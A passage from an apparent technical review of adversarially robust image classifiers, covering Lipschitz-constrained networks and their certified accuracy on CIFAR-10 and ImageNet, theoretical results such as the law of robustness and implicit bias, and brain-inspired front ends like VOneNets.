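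Lai and colleagues add a factor that fades out the loss for images with comfortable margins:

−T(1 − p)^β log p.

Here p is the probability of the correct class, computed after subtracting an offset of 2 and dividing by T = 0.75, and β is 5. When p reaches 0.5, the factor (1 − p)⁵ reduces the loss to about 3% of what it would otherwise be. This is called logit annealing.

They also trained a small network of orthogonal layers with plain cross-entropy, which isolates the layers' contribution. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent.

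| Loss | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.5 | 62.1 | 44.8 | 29.2 |
| Logit annealing | 76.9 | 63.4 | 47.2 | 32.6 |

Most of the robustness comes from the layers. When trained with an ordinary classification loss and no attacked images, the network provably resists every ℓ2 attack of size 0.14 on 62% of the test images. The special loss raises that share by about one percentage point, and by about three at the largest attack size.

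### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The next table shows progress on CIFAR-10, using figures reported by Lai et al. and Hu et al. All budgets are measured in the ℓ2 norm, and accuracies are percentages.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic training images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
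| SLL X-Large | 236 million | no | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.1 | 53.1 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
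| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

A provably robust architecture no longer has to be poor at classifying small photographs. The largest LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 92.7%, close to the 93.9% that people achieve and the 93.68% of the adversarially trained network that leads RobustBench.

The older AOL network beats every other network trained without synthetic data at a perturbation size of 108/255, despite having the lowest clean accuracy in the table. Much of that lead may come from its loss, which Prach and Lampert tuned for large margins. As with TRADES, a designer can trade clean accuracy for robustness, so a ranking at a single perturbation size is misleading.

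Adding synthetic training images helps more than most changes to the layers. With 4 million of them, BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 rises by 12 points. They matter even more for large networks. Without extra data, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger budgets. This form of overfitting also occurs in adversarial training. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the training set adds about 5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

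Results on ImageNet are much weaker. The usual budget there is also 36/255, and the comparison does not include AOL or SLL.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic training images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 98 million | no | 47.3 | 35.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 |
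| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |

A standard ResNet-50 classifies 76.52% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, and the best adversarially trained transformer classifies 83.9% correctly. Lipschitz networks remain well below both figures, even with two billion parameters, but Hu and colleagues find that their accuracy keeps rising with size. On a 400-class subset, with networks trained for an ℓ2 budget of 1, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less, and certified accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 layers.

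### How the budgets compare

These percentages can't be compared with the 73.71% at the top of RobustBench, because that benchmark lets the attacker make much larger changes to the input. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which is 12 times the 36/255 budget and 4 times the 108/255 budget.

A certified ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers changes of up to 0.65/255 to every value, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. A radius of 108/255 covers changes of up to 1.95/255. On ImageNet, the largest change that the standard ℓ∞ budget allows, measured in ℓ2, is about 43 times the ℓ2 budget in the table.

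An ℓ2 certificate covers large changes to a few values, which the standard ℓ∞ test omits, but it is almost useless for the ℓ∞ test itself. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per value would require a margin of 1.74 × √2 ≈ 2.46, and in one experiment by Lai and colleagues, no training image had a margin above 2.0.

### How Lipschitz networks fare under attack

A network's robustness lies between the lower limit given by a certificate and the upper limit given by an attack. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a smaller BRONet that was trained without synthetic images and had 81.1% clean accuracy.

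| ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9 | 76.1 |
| 72/255 | 55.3 | 69.7 |
| 108/255 | 40.4 | 62.6 |

The true worst case lies between the columns, and the gap between them widens with the budget. The gap also widens for the SLL networks in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), from up to 4.5 points at a budget of 36/255 to up to 21.7 points at a budget of 1. Part of the gap must exist because the certificate underestimates robustness, and part may exist because the attacks miss adversarial examples.

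Adversarial training still gives higher accuracy under attack at similar ℓ2 budgets. At a budget of 0.5, a WideResNet-70-16 trained against ℓ2 attacks keeps 84.97% accuracy, and one trained only against ℓ∞ attacks keeps 69.78%. BRONet keeps 62.6% at a slightly smaller budget of 0.42. Training on synthetic images would probably raise that figure, as it raises certified accuracy, but BRONet's clean accuracy with synthetic images is 87.2%, so it could lose only about 2 points under attack and still match 84.97%. LipNeXt has a better chance of matching it because its clean accuracy is higher, but Hu and colleagues report only certified results for it.

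Running ℓ∞ AutoAttack on the larger BRONet gives the most direct evidence on whether Lipschitz layers can replace adversarial training. The table compares the result with those for networks from earlier sections and two SABR networks, which were trained on computed bounds for a whole region around each image.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | Under attack, ℓ∞ 2/255 (%) | Under attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 (%) |
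|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training | 94.78 | – | 0.0 |
| BRONet, no attacked images | 81.6 | 68.8 | 21.0 |
| SABR, trained for 2/255 | 79.5 | 65.8 | – |
| SABR, trained for 8/255 | 52.0 | – | 35.7 |
| Madry and colleagues, adversarial training | 87.14 | – | 44.04 |
| RobustBench leader, adversarial training | 93.68 | – | 73.71 |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, BRONet is slightly more accurate under attack than SABR, a method designed for that budget. However, SABR certifies 62.6% of the images, while BRONet's ℓ2 certificate covers at most about 42%. At 8/255, BRONet's accuracy under attack is 21.0%. That improves on 0.0% without training on attacked images, but it is less than half of what adversarial training achieved in 2018, and BRONet's clean accuracy is also lower.

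Gradient masking is less of a concern here than with k-WTA, because a Lipschitz network's scores can't change abruptly and orthogonal layers preserve the gradient's norm. Still, the 21.0% is not a proven bound and was measured only with AutoAttack, so an adaptive attack could lower it. The network was also trained with a loss that targeted an ℓ2 radius of 0.42. A larger target might raise accuracy at 8/255 while further reducing clean accuracy.

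*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) tests the effect of the constraint more directly by comparing two small fully connected networks with the same clean accuracy, about 45% on CIFAR-10. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other had a bound of 7,618.8. As the allowed ℓ2 perturbation grew, accuracy fell gradually for the constrained network and sharply for the other. Because their clean accuracy matched, the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness can't explain the difference, but networks that are wrong more than half the time are a poor stand-in for modern classifiers.

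### Networks designed for ℓ∞ attacks

Measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm from the start could avoid the mismatch between budgets. If the network can't stretch ℓ∞ distances, a margin of M between the correct score and its highest rival certifies a radius of M/2, because an attacker can lower the correct score and raise the rival score at once, each by up to the full budget. Certifying a radius of 8/255 then requires a margin of only about 0.063.

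Ordinary layers work poorly under this rule. A layer that multiplies by a matrix has an ℓ∞ constant of at most 1 only if the absolute values of each unit's weights sum to at most 1. Each unit then computes a kind of average. A unit that weighs all 3,072 pixel values equally would change by 0.00016 if a single value changed by 0.5. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that, on some simple discrete datasets, standard Lipschitz networks can't achieve the certified ℓ∞ robustness that the data allow.

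An ℓ∞-distance net replaces the weighted sum. Each unit stores a vector w and outputs

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between any input value and its stored counterpart, plus an adjustable number b. If no input value moves by more than ε, the largest difference can't move by more than ε either. The guarantee holds whatever w is, so these networks pass the random-weights test, and two layers are enough to represent any Boolean function. The units recall the radial basis function networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested, which also compare the input with a stored point. They share the problem of being hard to train, since only the input value with the largest difference receives any gradient.

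Each unit in SortNet, from the same 2022 paper, sorts the absolute differences by size and takes a weighted sum, using weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest difference gives the ℓ∞-distance unit, while spreading it lets more inputs contribute. SortNet achieved higher certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks on several datasets and perturbation budgets.

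Making any kind of network provably robust at the full ℓ∞ budget still lowers its accuracy substantially. Among the certified-training methods that Lai and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 35.3%, and clean accuracy is only 49% to 52%.

### Certificates that turned out to be wrong

The theorem behind the margin certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but the program that issues certificates uses approximations. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo and built a model that the code certified as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test digits at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples within that budget for more than 98.42% of the digits.

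Spectral normalisation can lead to a certified radius that is too large. Programs usually estimate the spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until it lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. If each of 12 layers has a true constant of 1.02 where the certificate assumes 1, the radius can be 27% too large. Methods that approach the norm from above avoid this error.

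Some orthogonal layers have a similar weakness because they rely on approximation. Skew-orthogonal convolutions (SOC) cut off an infinite series after a few terms. Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) approximates a matrix square root over repeated rounds, and Lai and colleagues found that with a common choice of starting weights, the layer was still far from orthogonal after 50 rounds. BRO layers need no such approximation. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic to save time, and Brau and colleagues flag that arithmetic as a possible source of error.

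### Transformers

A transformer's attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention compares parts of the input with one another and uses the results to weight the same input. Because this multiplies the input by itself, the layer's slope grows with the size of the input, much as the slope of x² grows with x.

Newhouse and colleagues restored a finite bound by changing several components. They divided the comparison scores in attention by d, the length of the vectors compared, where a standard transformer divides by √d. They removed the normalisation layers, and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They also replaced the usual residual connection, x + block(x), which can double a distance at every layer, with a weighted average,

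((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) block(x),

where N is the number of layers. Parseval networks average their branches for the same reason.

This worked well on a small collection of Shakespeare's text, where a transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a lower loss than a standard baseline, though the baseline may have been poorly tuned. Bounding a transformer with 145 million parameters, trained on ordinary internet text, severely hurt its performance. Accuracy in this table is the percentage of next tokens (words or parts of words) that the network predicted correctly.

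| Transformer | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Largest internal value observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | none | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 160 |

The constrained transformer matched the baseline only with four times as much training text and a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to certify any useful robustness. The true Lipschitz constant is surely far smaller. The largest value inside that network was 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's, so the network operates far from its theoretical worst case. Newhouse and colleagues trained these transformers without the usual stabilising measures, whereas the same design with no limit on its weights failed to train. Limiting the weights therefore has a practical benefit for training, but they attacked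 only the small CIFAR-10 networks, so it is unknown whether the constrained transformers resist adversarial examples.

For images, designers have mostly kept the layout of a transformer but dropped attention. LipNeXt and the vision transformer *LipShiFT* (2025) both use shifts instead. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, LipShiFT's accuracy is within 7 points of an SLL network's. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

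## Whether accuracy and built-in robustness can coexist

Certifying every change of up to 8/255 costs current networks about half of their clean accuracy. If photographs themselves impose this loss, no architecture will avoid it. If the loss comes from present networks and training methods, a better design might. The case for a better design rests on five premises:

1. Photographs of different classes lie more than twice the perturbation budget apart.
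2. A smooth function therefore exists that is both accurate and robust.
3. A network with constrained layers can represent that function.
4. Practical amounts of data and practical network sizes are enough to learn it.
5. Standard training finds the robust function and not a fragile one.

### How far apart the classes are

If a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat differed by less than twice the attacker's perturbation budget, the attacker could turn both into the image halfway between them, and no classifier could label both correctly. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked for such pairs by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from every image to the nearest training image with a different label.

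| Dataset | Budget in their tests | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The closest pair in CIFAR-10 differs by 54/255, more than three times the 16/255 required for the argument. Restricted ImageNet would also meet the requirement at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. A few images are exceptions and are left out of the table. SVHN, for example, contains one picture that appears twice with different labels and one that is mostly noise.

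The classes are also well separated in the ℓ2 norm. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) reports that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. Half that distance is 2.29, which is more than 1.74, the largest ℓ2 perturbation an ℓ∞ attacker can make at 8/255.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because classes can be separated and still be hard to tell apart. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest of the 3,072 differences between two images' pixel values, so one differing pixel is enough to put them far apart. Two photographs of the same dog can be as far apart as a photograph of a dog and one of a cat. If the CIFAR-10 labels were shuffled at random, most images would still be far from every image with a different label, even though the labels would no longer have anything to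 do with what the images show.

### A function that is both accurate and robust

Given separated classes, Yang and colleagues construct a robust classifier explicitly. Let r be half the smallest distance between two classes, and give each class i the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest image of class i) / r.

The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106. A photograph of a dog scores 0 for "dog" and at least 0.212/0.106 = 2 for every other class. Moving an image by some amount can't change its distance to anything by more than that amount, so a change of size r raises the "dog" score to at most 1 and leaves the others at 1 or more. Any change smaller than r therefore leaves the answer correct. This r is about 27/255, more than three times the standard budget. The scores are also smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, about 9.4.

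Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict. The best-known argument that they do comes from Tsipras and colleagues, who invented a dataset where each input has one feature that usually agrees with the label and many weak features, each very noisy and shifted only a small amount s towards the correct label. Averaging the weak features gives nearly perfect accuracy, but an attacker who can move every feature by 2s can shift them all towards the wrong label. A classifier must therefore either ignore the weak features and lose accuracy, or use them and be vulnerable to attack. Yang and colleagues reply that the two classes in this example overlap, because the noise is unbounded, and that the attacker can make changes that are large compared with the gap between the classes. Neither is true of the image datasets they measured.

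A stronger objection is that some images are ambiguous. The construction needs the distance to every image a class could contain, but the measurements cover only the tens of thousands in the dataset. Adding more photographs could reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it. Yang and colleagues answer that very close pairs of images from different classes must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets, and so would reduce accuracy only slightly.

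That answer works for clean photographs but not for attacked ones, which needn't look like anything in the dataset. On the 727 attacked test images that Bartoldson and colleagues counted as invalid, the distance-based classifier would keep its original answer and count as robust, a case of excessive invariance. It handles label noise just as badly. The theorem guarantees stable answers even when the labels are wrong, so if a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", the classifier answers "dog" for that photograph and everything near it.

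Still, doubtful images make up a small part of CIFAR-10. They may explain a limit on robust accuracy near 90%, but not one at 74%, let alone the 21% that BRONet reaches under the same attack.

### What constrained networks can represent

A function with a small Lipschitz constant may still be out of reach for a network whose layers all have small Lipschitz constants. Huster and colleagues show this with the absolute value, |x|, which never stretches a distance. A ReLU network computes it as

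|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

In the ℓ∞ norm, the first layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the second, which sums the outputs of two units, has a constant of 2. Their product is 2, although the function's true constant is 1.

No other ReLU network does better. Huster and colleagues take the network's slope along a line through the input space and add up the sizes of all its changes, plus its size at the two far ends. They prove that this total is at most 2k for a ReLU network whose layer constants multiply to k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, for a total of 4, so k must be at least 2. Functions that bend more often need a larger k. Like |x|, a sine wave never stretches distances, but no finite k is enough to approximate it closely along its whole length.

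Sorting removes the problem, because a layer that sorts the pair (x, −x) and passes on the larger value computes |x| exactly, and every step has a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves that networks of norm-limited layers with GroupSort can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired. The proof doesn't cover weight matrices limited only by their spectral norm, as those in BRONet and LipNeXt are. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for a family of residual networks, even when their width is fixed.

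The choice of operation matters most for ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose a dataset has one all-zero input, labelled 0, and d inputs labelled 1, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere. The correct rule is a logical OR. If a unit's absolute weights sum to at most 1, at least one weight must be 1/d or smaller in size. Switching on the matching input value changes the unit's output by at most 1/d, so the certified radius is at most 1/(2d). Taking the maximum of the inputs would change the output by 1 and certify a radius of 1/2.

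*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* proves that extra layers don't help Lipschitz networks whose activations act on one value at a time. For every non-constant rule that depends only on how many inputs are switched on, there is a dataset that limits these networks to a certified radius of 1/(2d), where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, that is about 1/24 of one brightness level. Networks with MaxMin activations can exceed this limit, but for some rules their depth must grow in proportion to d, while ℓ∞-distance nets need only two layers.

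So constrained networks can represent the function, if they use the right operations. The theorems promise much less about size. González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026), in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, calculate how many weights a network of pairwise sorting layers needs to come within an error e of a target function on q inputs. The number grows like

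e^(−q/α),

where α measures how smooth the target is. For a target that merely has a bounded Lipschitz constant, α is 1, and halving the error multiplies the number of weights by 2^q. With q = 3,072, that is a number with 925 digits. If the images really varied in only 20 directions, it would be about a million. Smoother targets need far fewer weights.

This is what it takes to approximate the worst possible target everywhere in the input space. A classifier only has to give the right answer near real photographs, which is surely much easier, but nobody has calculated how much easier.

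### The law of robustness

A well-known theorem addresses size from the other direction, by proving that small networks can't fit noisy data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d inputs each and a family of models with p adjustable parameters. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, meaning the part of their variation that the inputs can't predict. With high probability, every model in the family whose average squared training error is below σ² by some amount τ has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

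(τ/σ) √(nd/p),

ignoring logarithms and a constant factor. Fitting n examples normally takes about n parameters. Fitting them smoothly takes about nd, which is d times as many.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model's parameters have limited size, and that its outputs vary smoothly with those parameters. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. High-dimensional Gaussian noise satisfies this condition, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

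The proof is short in outline. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1. A function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over the inputs, so it rarely takes both values. The chance that one fixed function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

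exp(p − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p). The bound is close to the best possible, because a model with n(d + 1) parameters can store all the training images and place a smooth bump at each one.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. This is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate of the smallest size a robust network can have.

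One reason is the constant factor. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, in which the square root is divided by 512. Even for a network with only 50,000 parameters, the minimum Lipschitz constant it implies is at most about 0.06, in units where a typical input has length 1, which is too low to rule out anything of interest. Constants in proofs like this are usually much too conservative, so the true minimum could lie anywhere in a wide range.

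The right value of d is uncertain too, because photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. If d is 20, the estimate for CIFAR-10 falls from 154 million parameters to 1 million. Bubeck and Sellke make a similar adjustment for MNIST and predict that robust networks need 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison between their prediction and these results highly speculative.

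Later results fit their ImageNet estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters less well. They suggested that the lack of good robust ImageNet models might be due simply to networks being too small. Wang and colleagues' transformer has since reached 71.0% robust accuracy with one billion parameters.

The law also doesn't apply to a network that never fits the noise. The network at the top of RobustBench trained on 300 million synthetic images, for which nd is almost a trillion, far more than the number of weights in any network on the leaderboard. This is consistent with the theorem, because a network can predict well without memorising every noisy label. The law also covers only the ℓ2 norm and squared error, although Bubeck and Sellke expect something similar to hold for ℓ∞.

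von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, adapt the law to classifiers. They replace the Lipschitz constant, which anyone can change by rescaling the scores, with the average distance from an image to the nearest point where the answer changes. A classifier that fits noisy labels almost perfectly and keeps this average distance large again needs about nd parameters. An average can hide many fragile images, however, so a large average distance doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy.

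Other work from 2026 extends the law to more cases. Peter shows that it still holds when the inputs have more extreme values than isoperimetry allows, provided there are enough training examples for the size of the model. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on weight size for two-layer ReLU networks, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The limit is still needed for three-layer networks, because Bubeck and Sellke found some with huge weights that violate the law.

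None of this shows that a large enough network will be robust. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues, who found that random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer, stay fragile at every size in the setting they studied.

### From training images to test images

The law describes how smoothly a model fits its training data, while robust accuracy concerns new images. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two. Suppose a model has Lipschitz constant L, and an attacker can move each input by a distance ρ. The attack changes the model's output by at most Lρ, so the average squared error on attacked training inputs is at most

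(√(clean training error) + Lρ)².

On new inputs, no model can get its average squared error below the noise level σ². If σ² = 0.04, the clean training error is 0 and Lρ = 0.1, then the error is at most 0.01 on attacked training inputs but at least 0.04 on attacked test inputs. A smooth model that has memorised noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is on new inputs.

More and colleagues also ask how large L must be for such a model. Without isoperimetry, their general answer is of order n^(1/d), the same as in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). For CIFAR-10 this is 50,000^(1/3072), or about 1.004, so adding training images hardly changes the requirement. A finer analysis, restricted to models with low error, gives a bound that depends on ρ but not directly on the number of parameters. The theory so far doesn't establish how large a network has to be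 to generalise robustly.

Experiments suggest that data is the tighter limit. When Yang and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, it classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. They used a ten-step PGD attack, which is fairly weak, but that can't explain a 50-point gap. The network had enough capacity to be robust on nearly all of its training data, but much of that robustness didn't carry over to the test images.

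Research on Lipschitz networks has moved towards the same problem. In 2018, Huster and colleagues found that their ReLU networks had similar robustness certificates on training and validation images, and concluded that the networks were too limited to fit the data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) instead attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data. LipNeXt's results are consistent with this, since enlarging the network without adding training images lowered its certified accuracy at the larger perturbation budgets.

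Synthetic images have relieved the shortage of training images for CIFAR-10, so practical amounts of data and practical network sizes are enough to reach the target on this dataset, at least with adversarial training.

### What standard training finds

After standard training, Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 0.00% accuracy under PGD. They estimated that its outputs could change about 16 times as steeply within the perturbation budget as those of the adversarially trained network. Their two standard networks did better on MNIST, keeping 86% and 60% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.1.

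A network with millions of weights can fit its training images in many ways, and gradient descent favours some of them even when the loss function doesn't distinguish between them. Theorists call this preference implicit bias. Earlier work had studied it in ReLU networks without offsets, trained in infinitely small steps. It showed that once such a network fits the data, its weights tend towards the values with the smallest sum of squares that classify every training image by a fixed margin, or at least towards a point that meets the standard conditions for a solution to this minimisation problem.

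A small sum of squared weights sounds as if it should make a network smooth, but it can do the opposite. Take 100 clusters of inputs, 50 labelled positive and 50 negative, whose centres have length 1 and are all perpendicular. Any two centres are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so a classifier could resist changes of up to about 0.71. Compare two networks that both give every centre a score of +1 or −1:

- The first has two ReLU units. One adds up the input's similarity to all the positive centres and the other does the same for the negative centres. Its squared weights sum to about 28.
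- The second has a separate unit for each cluster, which stays off until the similarity passes one half. Its squared weights and offsets sum to about 447.

The second network resists every change smaller than 0.5. The first can be fooled by a change of 0.1, because the attacker can move the input slightly away from all 50 centres of its own class and slightly towards all 50 centres of the other class, and the two units add up these effects. Sharing units among clusters allows smaller weights, so a preference for small weights leads to the fragile network.

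Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved a result of this kind in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) for two-layer ReLU networks whose training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. Every network that meets the conditions above is vulnerable to a change whose size, relative to the input, shrinks like one over the square root of the number of training examples, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist.

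Frei, Vardi and colleagues extended this to clustered data in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023). If the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular, the implicit bias of training leads to a network that classifies new inputs well, even when it has far more weights than it needs. The same bias makes the network fail under a change to the input of relative size about 1/√k, where k is the number of clusters.

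Changing the activation function can lead training to a robust network instead of a non-robust one. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Min and Vidal raise each ReLU output to a power p and divide the result by the length of the unit's weight vector raised to the power p − 1. Using similar clustered data, they analyse how units align with the clusters during training and find that the trained network generalises and resists attacks.

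The example with 100 clusters shows why this could work. With p = 3, two shared units need squared weights summing to about 1,414, while one unit per cluster needs only 200, so keeping the weights small now favours separate units. Cubing also weakens the attack. If an attacker raises the input's similarity to each of the 50 opposing centres by 0.02, then with plain ReLU and one unit per cluster, the contributions add up to 1 and cancel the correct cluster's score. When cubed, they add up to only 0.0004. The network with separate cubed units resists changes up to 0.71, the largest possible for these data.

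This is the clearest theoretical example of an architectural choice that makes standard training robust, but the setting is very simple. The networks have two layers, and the clusters barely overlap in direction. Raw photographs don't meet the second condition, because their pixel values are never negative, so any two reasonably bright ones point in broadly similar directions. The negative theorems depend on similar assumptions, so they don't prove that training must fail on photographs. The 0.00% on CIFAR-10 is better evidence for that claim.

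Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe a related mechanism that doesn't rely on clusters. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions of some features must overlap. The overlap does little harm if few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly, and the small overlaps add up to a large error.

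They tested this in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and the network's vulnerability, apart from a dip where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders, which are designed to break a network's activity into separate features, reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. This suggests that those networks had less superposition, but it is an indirect measure.

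If this account is right, standard training packs features together because that works well on typical images, and keeping them apart uses up capacity. Gorton and Lewis suggest this as one reason adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. A robust architecture would also need more units or fewer features. But Gorton and Lewis had no way to reduce superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't test whether doing so makes the network robust.

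### Existing and being learned

The premise about standard training is the weakest of the five, because it is false for ordinary architectures on CIFAR-10. The premises about separation and representation hold with modest reservations, but they are also the easiest to satisfy. The distance-based classifier exists for almost any collection of distinct images, even with shuffled labels, and Huster and colleagues warn that functions built this way probably generalise poorly. A proof that a robust classifier exists is therefore very weak evidence that a network will learn one.

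An architectural constraint can help by preventing a network from learning fragile functions. Lipschitz layers rule out some of these functions, which is why Lai and colleagues' small orthogonal network had certified robustness even when trained with plain cross-entropy. But a Lipschitz constraint allows functions with tiny margins as well as those with large ones, so the loss and the data still determine which kind the network learns.

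## Restricting which image features a network can use

Lipschitz layers limit how strongly a network responds to changes in its input, while other designs limit which features of an image it can use. The argument for these designs is that people barely notice adversarial perturbations, so a network that is fooled by them must be using features that people ignore, such as very fine texture. Preventing the network from using those features should make it harder to fool.

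This needs one more step, which is to show that an attacker can't use the features that remain. Suppose the first layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier replaces every 2 × 2 block of values with its average. A checkerboard pattern of +8/255 and −8/255 averages to zero and disappears. But the attacker can raise all four values in a block by 8/255, and the average then rises by the full 8/255. The image still has 768 block averages. To respond to an evenly coloured block as strongly as a classifier with pixel weights of 0.01, the new classifier needs weights of 0.04, and the attacker can move its score by

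768 × 0.04 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96,

which is exactly as much as when the classifier had all 3,072 values to work with.

These networks compute h(P(x)), where P extracts the permitted features from the image x and h is the rest of the network. The designs restrict P but don't limit how steep h can become in training. The steeper h is, the more easily a small change in the permitted features can flip the answer.

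### Simulating the visual cortex

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues replaced the first block of several ImageNet networks with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process visual input. They had compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1. Networks whose internal activity better predicted the neurons' responses tended to be more robust to very small perturbations. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the adversarially trained networks.

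The front end of these VOneNets has three stages:

1. A bank of Gabor filters scans the image. Each filter is a small striped patch that responds to edges of a particular orientation and fineness. The team drew the filters' settings from measurements of V1, and training never changes them.
2. Half of the channels imitate the cortex's simple cells by applying ReLU. The other half imitate complex cells by combining two filters with offset stripes, so that the response doesn't depend on the exact position of an edge.
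3. Each unit adds random noise with a variance equal to its activation, because the responses of real neurons vary in roughly this way.

The rest of the network is ordinary and is trained in the standard way. The team attacked it with PGD under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits, averaging the gradient over ten draws of the noise at each step. The ℓ∞ budgets were 1/1020 and 1/255, so the larger was a quarter of the standard ImageNet budget. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

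| ResNet-50 version | Clean | Under PGD | Common corruptions |
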